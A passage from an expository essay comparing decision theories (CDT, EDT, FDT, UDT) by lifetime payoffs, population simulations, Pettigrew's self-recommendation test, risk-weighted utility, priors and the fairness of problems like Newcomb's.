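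She could instead include the people the doctor decided not to create and give each of them a utility of zero. Payers would then average $989,010 and refusers $10,000, as in the desert. But it's unclear why people who never exist should have a utility of zero, or any utility at all.

Totals avoid this problem, but they can favor a theory that has more users with worse lives. Suppose a theory's only user has a life worth 100. If she used a different theory, she would accept an offer that lowered her own life's value to 90 and created nine more users with lives worth 20 each. The second theory has a total of 90 + 9 × 20 = 270 but an average of 27. Someone who expected to live the life of a random user would much prefer the first theory, even though it has the lower total.

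### Theories with no users or infinitely many

A newly invented theory has no users, so their average utility is undefined and their total utility is zero. That total is higher than the total for any theory whose users have more bad than good in their lives. If dying in the desert counts as −$1,000,000 and surviving without paying counts as 0, payers lose $10,990 on average, so their theory has a lower total than a theory nobody uses.

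Theories that have users are also hard to compare if one theory's users differ from another's in other ways, such as living in richer countries. An evaluator should ask how well the same people would do if they used each theory.

An evaluator could consider possible agents who use a theory, even if no actual person does. This adapts a suggestion by Schwarz about FDT. He asks why a user of FDT shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, instead of imagining a different output for her decision function. Some possible agents do choose that option, so she wouldn't have to imagine a mathematical falsehood.

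Someone comparing theories by their users' expected lifetime utility needs to know how probable each kind of life is, because some possible users of any theory are heirs to fortunes and others are dying in deserts. If she used different probabilities for different theories without a good reason, she would be comparing the users' luck.

Infinitely many users cause trouble for both totals and averages. Suppose that infinitely many payers and infinitely many refusers each meet the driver in the desert. With survival worth $1,000,000 and death worth nothing, both groups have infinite totals, so neither is ahead. Among the payers, there are infinitely many survivors and infinitely many people who died. The evaluator could list one survivor followed by 199 of the dead, then another survivor followed by another 199, and never run out of either. As she works through the list, the payers' average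 approaches

$999,000 ÷ 200 = $4,995,

which is less than the $10,000 she would expect for refusers. With a different list, she could make the payers' average anything from 0 to $999,000.

She could require the list to follow a natural order, such as the users' distance from a certain place, but she would have to justify the choice. A simpler method is to consider the prospects of a single representative user. A payer has a 99% chance of survival however many other payers there are, so her expected utility is $989,010. This method also works for a theory with no users, since the evaluator can ask what someone would expect if she used it. It is the most workable version of the lifetime criterion, but it no longer involves everyone who uses a theory. It also doesn't settle what to do about the doctor's patients, because the evaluator still has to decide whether a representative user might be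 someone who never exists.

### A simulated population

Topper compares theories by simulating a population in which successful users multiply. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| Agent's choice | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 1 |
| Defect | 10 | 4 |

A third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate and a third use FDT. The defectors act as CDT users would. Before choosing, each agent receives a 90% accurate signal of the opponent's type, which defectors and cooperators ignore. In the first generation, FDT users cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT user and defect otherwise. They assume that another FDT user who receives the same signal will make the same choice.

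Each generation lasts 100 rounds, with new random pairs in every round. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favoring high scorers, and removes 1%, with low scorers more likely to be removed. It also changes 0.1% of the agents to a random type, to represent mutation.

In the first generation, FDT users can expect 6.8 points a round, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Topper reports that FDT tended to take over, including in six trials with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT users never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they spread no faster than defectors. Their share began to grow when the signal was right about 65% of the time. They also took over a population of mostly defectors, but only with mutation. Without it, there were still about nine defectors for every FDT user.

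A second experiment used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with 1,500 users of each theory, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. Users of FDT could expect 9,910 a round, and users of CDT 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when everyone started out using CDT. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six trials, all with a predictor who was right at least 68.9% of the time.

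These results give users of CDT little reason to change their minds. They already accept the average payoffs, and agents who get more will multiply if the program copies high scorers. The simulations are more informative about the conditions under which cooperation can spread, such as how accurate the signals must be.

Topper left EDT out because it has problems and is unpopular. EDT users also cooperate with an opponent they expect to choose as they do, so the first experiment gives no clear reason to prefer FDT to EDT. The second experiment could have shown a difference between the two theories, since EDT users take both boxes when they can see the million.

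Success in this kind of simulation also differs from success by the lifetime criterion. Agents multiply if they do better than others in the same population, which they can do partly by making the others worse off. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs show how much the comparison depends on who else is playing. In the last column of the table below, users of FDT follow the same rule as in the first generation.

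| Type of agent | Average in the initial mixed population | Average if everyone is of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Users of FDT | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Defectors | 6.1 | 4 |
| Cooperators | 3.1 | 7 |

Cooperators do worst in the mixed population but best when each type is in a population of its own. FDT users do slightly worse than cooperators in that case because a wrong signal sometimes leads them to defect against each other. An evaluator who scores each theory as if everyone used it would therefore choose unconditional cooperation over FDT, although a single defector among cooperators would get 10 points a round while everyone else got 7 or less.

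## Whether the definition presupposes a decision theory

To apply the lifetime criterion, an evaluator has to work out what someone could expect if she used a given theory. Users of CDT and users of EDT understand this "if" differently, as they do in the formula for expected utility, so they can score the same theory differently. Critics therefore object that the criterion is circular, because an evaluator needs a decision theory before she can find out which one is best.

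### Scoring a theory before and after the prediction

Suppose a woman decides on Saturday which decision theory to use from then on, and she will face Newcomb's problem on Monday. We can score each theory causally, by only what adopting it would bring about, or evidentially, by what she could expect on learning that she had adopted it.

Suppose first that the predictor studied her on Friday and has already filled the boxes. Let c be the woman's probability that the million is in box B. Nothing she does on Saturday can change the contents, so the causal scores are

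one-boxing theory: c × $1,000,000,

two-boxing theory: c × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The two-boxing theory is ahead by $1,000 whatever c is. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, even about people who change theories over the weekend, then adopting a one-boxing theory is excellent evidence that the million is there. The evidential scores are $990,000 for the one-boxing theory and $11,000 for the two-boxing theory.

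Now suppose the predictor does not study her until Sunday. The theory she adopts on Saturday then affects what the predictor finds, so the causal scores match the evidential ones.

| When the predictor studies her | Causal score | Evidential score |
|---|---|---|
| Before she adopts the theory | Two-boxing ahead by $1,000 | One-boxing ahead by $979,000 |
| After she adopts the theory | One-boxing ahead by $979,000 | One-boxing ahead by $979,000 |

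Judging theories from the prior doesn't remove the disagreement in the first row, because the evaluator still has to decide whether the prior probability that the million is in the box should vary with the theory she is scoring.

### The successor that a user of CDT would choose

Users of CDT can therefore have good reason, by their own standard, to stop using CDT. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) mention a pill that turns people into one-boxers. Causal decision theorists accept that someone should pay for the pill if she can take it before the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the pill would be worth up to $979,000 to her. After the prediction, a user of CDT would refuse the pill even if it were free, because taking it would lead her to leave $1,000 behind.

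She wouldn't replace CDT with FDT, though. Suppose she will play two games next week, one with a predictor who studied her on Friday and one with a predictor who will study her on Sunday. On Saturday she can adopt any rule. Let M be c × $1,000,000, the expected contents of the box that the first predictor has already filled.

| Rule adopted on Saturday | Causal score | Evidential score |
|---|---|---|
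| Take both boxes in both games | M + $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Take one box in both games | M + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Take both boxes in the first game and one in the second | M + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |

A user of CDT adopts the third rule because it gets her the million from the second predictor, whom she can still influence, without giving up the $1,000 from the first. By the evidential score, the same rule forgoes $979,000.

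The rule has to depend on what her decision on Saturday can affect, and the date of the prediction is only a rough guide to that. If the second predictor worked entirely from a brain scan made on Friday, the successor would take both boxes in that game too, however late the predictor made her forecast. The successor would also take both boxes against someone who predicted her choices from her genes.

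It is odd for a theory of rationality to depend on when someone adopted it. Suppose two women have the same beliefs and values and both start out using CDT. They will treat Friday's predictor differently if one could change her rule on Thursday and the other only on Saturday. Greene's experiments on theories need a starting date for a similar reason.

Users of EDT would also replace their theory, but the successor they choose depends on what they have already seen. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a user of EDT who hasn't yet looked at the boxes would commit herself to leaving the $1,000, even if the predictor has already filled them, because her commitment is evidence that she will find the million. Once she has seen the million, she would refuse to make that commitment.

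### Whether a neutral measure is possible

Caspar Oesterheld, who has studied how users of CDT could arrive at ex ante optimal policies, thinks the circularity is general. In a post on the lack of performance metrics for CDT and EDT, he writes that decision theorists don't agree on how to measure whether one theory does better than another, even on a single problem. He finds it plausible that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because someone who had a plausible measure could fairly easily work out which theory goes with it, and vice versa.

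He makes a related point in a comment on *Splitting Decision Theories*, a post that proposes comparing theories on the problems where they disagree. The problems that seriously test theories tend to be ones where the right choice isn't obvious. We can't score the theories' answers to such a problem without first deciding which answer is right.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another online essay, lists eight things someone might mean by saying that one theory is better than another. One is that agents would do better if a miracle overrode their programming at the moment of choice and made them follow the theory. CDT wins by that measure, because the predictor can't foresee the miracle, and a predictable one-boxer who is made to take both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. Another is that the actual people who choose as the theory recommends tend to do better, and EDT wins by that measure. Other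 items on the list concern people who adopt a theory, or programmers who build it into an agent.

The essay concludes that probably no theory is best as a matter of fact, because once we say exactly what we want from a theory, we have nothing left to argue about. This goes too far, since people could still argue that one of these measures is the right one for judging rational choice, just as they argue about which theory is right. But Oesterheld's point would still apply, because anyone who accepted the argument for the measure would have little further use for the scores.

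The choice of measure matters less to someone with a practical purpose. If a parent is deciding how to bring up a daughter, and nobody has yet made predictions about her, the causal and evidential scores for Newcomb's problem are the same. But they differ if a predictor studied the parent twenty years ago and inferred from this how the daughter would turn out.

### Comparisons that both sides accept

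A defender of the criterion might reply that she needs only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, such as that it is better to become a one-boxer before a predictor studies you. But this agreement doesn't extend to a whole life. Most people have already left traces from which somebody could predict them, and learned things they would have had to ignore under the best policy. As the two games show, a causal and an evidential evaluator who both recommend one-boxing against Sunday's predictor will still recommend different rules overall.

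Another candidate for common ground is that nobody should follow a plan when she is certain that another would have been better for her. The usual example is an objection to Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose someone must choose between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that gives her 3 units if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She must then choose between another sure unit and a gamble that gives her 3 units if it doesn't rain tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A user of Maximin takes the sure unit both times and finishes with 2. If she had taken both gambles, she would have finished with 3 whether or not it rained.

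Users of CDT and EDT can all agree that this is a bad result, but it gives them little guidance on how to choose. Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out on the Effective Altruism Forum that such arguments show only that people should act as if they had some set of probabilities and utilities. The arguments don't establish which probabilities people should have, or even that they should consult probabilities when they decide.

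The two sides don't agree on how dominance applies in Newcomb's problem, because they disagree about whether to hold the contents of box B fixed. The weather is a better example because it doesn't depend, in any sense that matters to either side, on which gambles someone takes.

People also appeal to intuitive verdicts. A defender of FDT might say that you should obviously cooperate with an exact copy of yourself, and count it as a failure for CDT that its users defect. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues against this, comparing it to playing a game of chance because playing feels right and then assigning a high probability to winning to justify the feeling. On this view, a verdict about what to choose needs support from reasons that make the option worth choosing, so the evaluator can't assume that cooperating with your copy is right and credit theories for recommending it.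 Clifton and his co-author likewise deny that such intuitions are an objective measure of how well a theory performs.

### Asking whether a theory recommends itself

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) proposes a weaker test that doesn't need a neutral measure. He accepts that we can't judge a decision theory as a means to our ends without some account of which means are rational, but he says we can apply the theory to the choice between itself and its rivals. A theory is self-recommending if it permits choosing itself, and self-undermining if it doesn't. Pettigrew thinks no self-undermining theory can be correct.

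Pettigrew arrives at the test by criticizing arguments like the one about the rain, which show that Maximin does badly when its users face one particular pair of choices. Its users might do well enough in other situations to make up for this, and we need a decision theory to weigh the bad results against the good. To avoid begging the question, he uses the theory under examination.

He also has a more direct argument. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct. Then everything it forbids is irrational, including choosing as it recommends. But it can't be irrational to choose as the correct theory recommends, at least for an ideal agent who can use the theory easily and without giving anything up. So the theory isn't correct.

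To apply the test, imagine an agent who doesn't know which decision problem she will face. She has to leave instructions for a stand-in who will choose for her. A complete set of instructions, which Pettigrew and colleagues call a picking strategy, selects one option from every problem that might come up. For an agent who maximizes expected utility, the score of a picking strategy s is

V(s) = Σ μ(D) × EU(s(D)).

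Here μ(D) is the probability that she will face problem D, s(D) is the option that the strategy selects from D, and EU(s(D)) is that option's expected utility by her present credences. (With infinitely many possible problems, an integral replaces the sum.)

In the proof, the sum splits into separate parts, as it did for the woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. Expected utility theory selects an option with the highest expected utility from each problem, so no other strategy can have a larger term anywhere in the sum, and therefore none can have a larger total.

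In Pettigrew's example, a patient is 40% confident that she has Illness 1 and 60% confident that she has Illness 2. Medicine 1 would leave her with a utility of 9 if she has Illness 1 and 3 if she has Illness 2. Medicine 2 would leave her with 0 if she has Illness 1 and 10 if she has Illness 2. Their expected utilities are 5.4 and 6, so she should take Medicine 2. Suppose she might instead have to choose between Medicine 3, worth 8 under Illness 1 and 2 under Illness 2, and Medicine 4, worth 4 under either. Medicine 3 has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. If the two problems are equally likely, her four possible strategies score as follows.

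| From the first pair | From the second pair | Expected utility of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 2 | Medicine 3 | 5.2 |
| Medicine 2 | Medicine 4 | 5.0 |
| Medicine 1 | Medicine 3 | 4.9 |
| Medicine 1 | Medicine 4 | 4.7 |

The best strategy is the one the patient would follow herself. A stand-in who also maximized expected utility but was 50% confident in each illness would choose Medicines 1 and 3, and she would rather not leave the decision to him.

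The 2023 draft proves the result for choices between two options with two possible states of the world. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek posted a joint version on PhilArchive in September 2025, and *Theory and Decision* published the paper online that October. The joint version allows any finite number of states and more than two options. It also shows that no other kind of strategy does as well, except strategies that differ only on problems the agent is certain she won't face. The result still holds if the problem she faces is evidence about the world, but she then has to update on that evidence before she maximizes expected utility. For example, a bookmaker may offer generous odds on a tennis player because he knows the player is injured, so the agent has to take the offer into account when judging how likely the player is to win.

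### Theories that give extra weight to risk

Some theories fail the test, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. In her theory, an agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and R is the agent's risk function. If R(p) = p², a coin toss that pays 3 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to the agent, who therefore prefers a sure payment of 1. A user of expected utility theory would value the toss at 1.5 and choose it over the sure payment.

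In 2023, Pettigrew calculated how users of Buchak's theory would rank risk functions of the form R(p) = pᵐ. An agent is risk-averse if m is above 1 and risk-seeking if it is below 1. He considered choices between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states obtains. One state is 30% likely, and every payoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| The agent's own exponent | Exponents that she would expect to serve her better |
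|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | Between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1.5 | Between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Between 1.2 and 2 |

Each agent would rather leave her decisions to someone with less extreme attitudes to risk. The risk-seeking agents, but not the two risk-averse ones, would even prefer a user of ordinary expected utility theory, whose exponent is 1, to someone exactly like themselves.

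These calculations cover particular risk functions. The 2025 version adds a simpler argument that covers any theory permitting a pattern of preferences described by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million, but nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences.

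Pettigrew and colleagues imagine an agent who might have to choose between two investments. Safe pays £1 million whatever happens. Risky pays nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has a probability of 1/11, and £5 million otherwise. She has an 11% chance of getting this choice, and otherwise she will receive £1 million. She has to give her stockbroker instructions now.

If she tells the stockbroker to choose Safe, she is certain of £1 million. If she tells him to choose Risky, she has a 0.11 × 1/11 = 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of £5 million, and an 89% chance of £1 million. These are Allais's first pair of options, so she tells him to choose Safe. She may still prefer Risky when she faces the two investments herself.

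A user of Buchak's theory can be in this position. Suppose £1 million is worth 1 to her, £5 million is worth 2, and R(p) = p².

| What she is choosing | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| An investment, by Buchak's theory | 1 | 1.65 |
| Instructions, by Buchak's theory | 1 | 0.99 |
| An investment, by expected utility | 1 | 1.82 |
| Instructions, by expected utility | 1 | 1.09 |

An agent who prefers Safe when she faces the investments herself will also give instructions that conflict with her preference if she gets nothing, instead of £1 million, when the choice never comes up. Her instructions then amount to a choice between Allais's second pair of gambles, so she tells the stockbroker to choose Risky. If she is indifferent between the investments, adding £1 to each of Risky's payoffs makes her prefer it, but she still tells the stockbroker to choose Safe in the first version, where she gets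 £1 million if the choice never comes up.

### Replies on behalf of the risk-weighted theories

A defender could say that Buchak's theory applies to ordinary choices, not to choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its proponents present it as a theory for every decision. The agent's instructions also give her the same chances of the same payoffs as an ordinary gamble would, so it is hard to see why she should evaluate the instructions by different rules.

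Another option is to let the agent change her credences, when she learns which problem she faces, in whatever way would make her later choices match her instructions. An offer of the investment would then have to make her less confident that the company will survive, even though the offer is no evidence about the company. Pettigrew and colleagues consider this consequence hard to accept.

The most promising reply is that the example relies on strange odds, since few people are 11% confident that they will face one particular choice and certain that they will otherwise face none. In a 2025 lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew gives a case in which a very risk-averse agent does recommend her own way of choosing. She is 50% confident that a tennis player will win, and her risk function is R(p) = p³. A £1 bet makes a £2 profit if it wins. By her theory, a single bet is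 worth −1 + 0.125 × 3 = −0.625, so she declines every bet.

There is a 50% chance that someone will offer her a bet on the player winning and then a bet on her losing. By declining both, she gives up a certain profit of £1. But there is also a 50% chance that both offers will be bets on the player winning. If she took every bet, she would make £1 with probability 0.5, make £4 with probability 0.25 and lose £2 with probability 0.25. Her theory values this at

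−2 + 0.75³ × 3 + 0.25³ × 3 ≈ −0.69,

while declining everything is worth 0. She also prefers always declining to every other combination that she could carry out. By her own standard, avoiding the risk of losing £2 makes up for missing the sure profit.

Whether a risk-weighted theory passes depends on which problems its user expects. Pettigrew and colleagues say they have no result covering every plausible set of expectations, but they tried nine credences from 0.1 to 0.9, exponents from 0.5 to 2 (excluding 1, which amounts to maximizing expected utility), and 25 ways of distributing the possible payoffs. In every case, the agent preferred the strategy of someone with a slightly different exponent. This is fairly strong evidence that the trouble doesn't come only from contrived odds, but it covers only risk functions of one mathematical form and choices between two options.

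### Why the test doesn't settle Newcomb's problem

The proof for expected utility theory assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses. Each option's expected utility then uses the same probabilities, whatever strategy selects it. The assumption is reasonable for a patient who can't change which illness she has. Pettigrew said in 2023 that he was leaving causal and evidential decision theory for later work.

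In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's strategy. If a user of CDT chooses a strategy on Saturday, before the predictor studies her on Sunday, she selects one-boxing. On Monday, however, CDT recommends taking both boxes, so CDT is self-undermining as the test is worded. EDT passes in the original problem but fails in the transparent version, because its users would prefer to be people who leave the $1,000.

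In the 2025 handout, Pettigrew raises the worry that every theory for such cases may be self-undermining. The joint paper proposes that the correct theory should have to recommend itself only when an agent's choice of strategy has no causal or evidential effect on which problems she will face or what the options are worth. If her choice does have such an effect, she may have a good reason, unrelated to any fault in her theory, to prefer another strategy. The pill, for example, causes her to face a full box.

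The restriction is sensible, but it excludes nearly all the problems on which CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT disagree. Without the restriction, Pettigrew's direct argument would count against both CDT and EDT. A causal decision theorist could reply, as usual, that it may be rational to become a one-boxer even though one-boxing is irrational.

A theory also doesn't have to be correct to pass. Pettigrew's example is a theory that permits every option in every problem, so it permits its users to choose any decision theory, including itself, but it doesn't help anyone decide. Maximin also recommends itself in some cases, although its users give up a sure gain in the example about the rain. Expected utility theory recommends itself to an agent with any credences, so the patient who is 40% confident in Illness 1 and the stand-in who is 50% confident will each prefer to make the decision themselves. For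 agents with imprecise credences, the 2025 version reaches more qualified conclusions than the 2023 draft.

### Agents that keep their own decision procedure

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a similar test for problems in which the world does respond to the agent's policy. They want to know when an AI system that could rewrite itself wouldn't want to, but their definitions apply to any agent. They treat an agent's life as a series of decision points. An agent at one point trusts her later self if, given the opportunity, she wouldn't prefer to modify it. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

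Demski and colleagues regard this as a strict condition of rationality and say that CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem. In what they describe as mathematical sketches, they prove that two versions of UDT meet it under certain assumptions.

In their model, some of the acts in a policy are self-modifications, which force the agent to give a particular response to some other observation. Every policy with self-modifications has a counterpart without any, under which the agent's behavior looks the same from the outside. For example, if a policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart has the robot only pretend to use the iron and then act as the rewired robot would have.

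The first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. It concerns UDT 1.1, the version whose users rank complete policies, and shows that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy with self-modifications. Any policy with self-modifications has a counterpart that behaves the same way without them, and by the fairness assumption the two have the same expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "rewire yourself to take one box, then take one box" is worth exactly as much as "take one box", so the agent has nothing to gain from the rewiring.

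Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result. An agent who works out her entire policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self to decide anything. Realistic agents have to do some new thinking in each situation, and their earlier selves can't always predict what they will conclude. So Demski and colleagues turn to UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's original version, in which the agent chooses only the best response to her present observation.

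An agent like this can fail to coordinate with herself. Suppose she chooses twice between a red and a green button. Her memory of the first choice is erased before the second, but someone tells her each time which attempt it is. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let r be her probability that she presses red on the other attempt, and suppose her present choice doesn't change it. Pressing red is then worth 5r and pressing green 10(1 − r), so she presses red if r is more than 2/3. If she presses red both times for this reason, she gets $5 when she could have had $10. She would want to force herself to press green on the other attempt if she could.

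The second theorem therefore needs an extra assumption that rules out such traps. If some policy is at least as good as the one the agent actually follows, then each of its acts, considered separately, must also look at least as good to her as the act she actually performs. The button game violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green once looks worse. Given fairness and the extra assumption, a user of UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the agent trusts herself because they have assumed that she considers her own decisions good, and they go on to look for assumptions that would require her to reason about those decisions.

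Neither theorem removes the original objection. Both use a policy's expected utility conditional on the agent's having that policy, which is close to the evidential score. A user of CDT facing Friday's predictor would reject that calculation, because no change she makes to herself on Saturday can fill the box. The theorems show that UDT's users would keep UDT if they judged it by their own standard, much as Pettigrew's proof shows that users of expected utility theory would keep their theory in simpler problems.

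People also disagree about whether agents should want this kind of stability. In his comment on *Splitting Decision Theories*, Oesterheld observes that it conflicts with another attractive principle, that outcomes an agent knows to be impossible shouldn't affect her choice. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows that principle refuses to pay after the coin lands tails, but before the toss she would have wanted to become someone who pays.

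## How the ranking depends on the prior and the problems counted

An evaluator who has chosen a way of scoring theories still needs a prior. Even if her prior is precise, meaning that it assigns a definite probability to everything that might happen, another evaluator with an equally precise prior could rank the theories differently. This can happen on a familiar problem like Newcomb's.

### Before or after the prediction

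Meacham's cohesive decision theory ranks plans by the agent's initial credences. Greene requires it to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. If agents evaluate plans evidentially, the theory recommends not smoking, because planning not to smoke is a sign of good health. Greene therefore interprets the theory causally, so a one-boxing plan earns more money only if the agent adopts it before the prediction.

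In Greene's example, the predictor makes her prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent who goes back to her initial credences sets aside all her evidence, including the date, so she has to ask how likely it is that the present moment falls before that noon. Call this probability t, and suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the prediction is still to come, binding herself to one-boxing gets the agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If the predictor has already filled the box, it costs her $1,000. The one-boxing plan is therefore better by

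t × $999,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000 = t × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive only if t is greater than 0.001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, t must be greater than 1 in 980.

Whether the agent meets that condition depends on which dates she considers possible. Suppose she thinks that today is equally likely to be any of 100,000 days, and that the prediction comes at the end of the 500th. Then t is 0.005, and she takes one box. If she adds 900,000 later days, t falls to 0.0005 and she takes both, although nothing about the boxes or the predictor has changed. The threshold also depends on the prizes. For a perfect predictor, it is the amount in box A divided by the prize that box B may hold, so putting $400,000 in box A would raise it to 0.4.

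Greene points out that adopting a one-boxing theory before the prediction is still the most profitable option despite such changes. He suggests that FDT might solve the problem, since its users ask what follows from their decision function's output and don't need to know the date.

### Predictors who reward the opposite choice

An evaluator also has to decide which problems people will face and how often. For example, a second predictor might be as accurate as the usual one but put the million in box B only if she expects the agent to take both boxes. At 99% accuracy, the average payoffs are as follows.

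| | Usual predictor | Contrary predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Advantage of one-boxing | $979,000 | −$981,000 |

If agents could recognize the contrary predictor, users of all four theories would take both of her boxes. But suppose they can't tell the two predictors apart, and let s be the probability of facing the usual one. One-boxing is then better by

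s × $979,000 − (1 − s) × $981,000 = s × $1,960,000 − $981,000,

which is positive only if s is above about 50.05%. If the two predictors are equally common, the agent's choice is no guide to what is in box B, and two-boxers come out ahead by the $1,000 in box A.

Users of EDT, FDT and UDT choose according to the mix of predictors they expect, so they also take both boxes if they think the contrary predictor is at least as common as the usual one. They can do worse than users of CDT if the evaluator's prior differs from theirs. Suppose users of FDT are 60% confident of facing the usual predictor, but the evaluator's probability is only 40%. By the evaluator's prior, they average $402,000 by taking one box, while users of CDT average $599,000 by taking both. Greene would not count this against FDT, because he makes the users' beliefs accurate before comparing theories. With accurate beliefs,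 users of FDT never do worse than users of CDT here, but they do better only if the usual predictor is more common.

Some predictors are more ordinary and don't respond to the agent's decision at all. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends a version of FDT whose users follow CDT unless they find something in the world that matches their own way of deciding closely enough for them to profit from it. They take both boxes if the predictor bases her prediction on their nationality, and usually if she is a perceptive person relying on instinct. If she simulates them, they take one box. If they can tell whether they are in the simulation, they take one box when simulated and both when real.

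A predictor who goes by the agent's nationality has much less effect on the ranking than a contrary one, because one-boxing against her gives up only $1,000. If every predictor either goes by nationality or simulates the agent with 99% accuracy, one-boxing is the better policy as long as more than 1 in 980 predictors are simulators.

Rare exceptions matter more when they are expensive. In a blackmail problem described by Yudkowsky and Soares, a program will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000, and publication would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer, whom the secret would also harm, runs the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. Users of CDT and EDT pay when threatened, so they receive threats. Users of FDT refuse, so they receive threats only by mistake. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, while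 paying costs $1,000.

A few blackmailers might be careless and run the program without predicting anything. If one in 9,000 is careless, refusing costs about $1,011 on average, so paying becomes the better policy. An evaluator would need a very exact estimate of how common careless blackmailers are, which she is unlikely to have.

### Which problems are fair

The ranking also depends on whether the evaluator leaves some problems out as unfair. Greene excludes problems he calls theory-intensional, which reward or punish agents for the theory they use. For example, he doesn't count it against CDT if a demon kills everyone who uses it. He compares this to a drug trial in which someone has poisoned all the patients receiving a flu treatment and none of those receiving the placebo, so the deaths aren't evidence about whether the treatment works.

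Yudkowsky and Soares have a stricter rule, under which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. This rule also excludes problems that reward her for what she would do in a different problem.

| Who gets the money | Greene | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Users of a named theory | Excluded | Excluded |
| People who would two-box if they ever faced Newcomb's problem | Counted | Excluded |
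| People the predictor expects to one-box in the present game | Counted | Counted |

Suppose a patron gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows theory A and nothing to anyone else. Both rules exclude this case, along with that of the dinner host who feeds guests according to which theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would beat every other theory if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who followed it.

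The patron is harder to exclude if she pays people according to their choices. She might ask everyone about a hundred decision problems and pay those who always answer as A recommends. She would pay mostly the same people without needing to know which theory they used, so Greene's rule seems to allow her. Yudkowsky and Soares could still exclude her because she rewards answers about other problems.

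But she may need only one problem, if A's followers choose differently from everyone else in it. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which counts under both rules, comes close. Of the four theories, only FDT and UDT recommend leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full, so the predictor in effect pays their users and hardly anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box. Anyone can qualify for the million by predictably doing so, whereas a person may have no say in which decision procedure she runs. This is a real difference, since someone who normally uses CDT but makes an exception for this game gets the million from the predictor and nothing from the original patron. However, an evaluator who compares theories assumes that their users always follow them, so someone who makes exceptions no longer counts as a user of CDT.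 The distinction is therefore less helpful to the evaluator than to someone facing the boxes.

A causal decision theorist could instead use Wells's test of equal opportunities. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, so it would no longer count against CDT. The rule that Yudkowsky and Soares use has the opposite bias. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, her policy determines how well she fares, and nobody can do better than a person with the best policy. They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but this is much less impressive if the definition of fairness nearly guarantees it. Their rule is principled because it treats bribes for every theory alike, but it can't also be used to argue for judging theories by their users' policies.

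Yudkowsky and Soares also admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of a woman who uses FDT and punishes anyone who acts the way the copy does. The woman always loses, while a user of CDT might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the game seems rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fair comparison is with a user of CDT who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the matching game for every problem and every theory.

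In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case where he thinks FDT's users do much worse than CDT's. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A defender of FDT could object that the man's existence depended on his father's choice as well as on his own. She could also count the people who would never have been born, but then she would have to assign them a utility, as in the case of the doctor who creates only people who will pay her.

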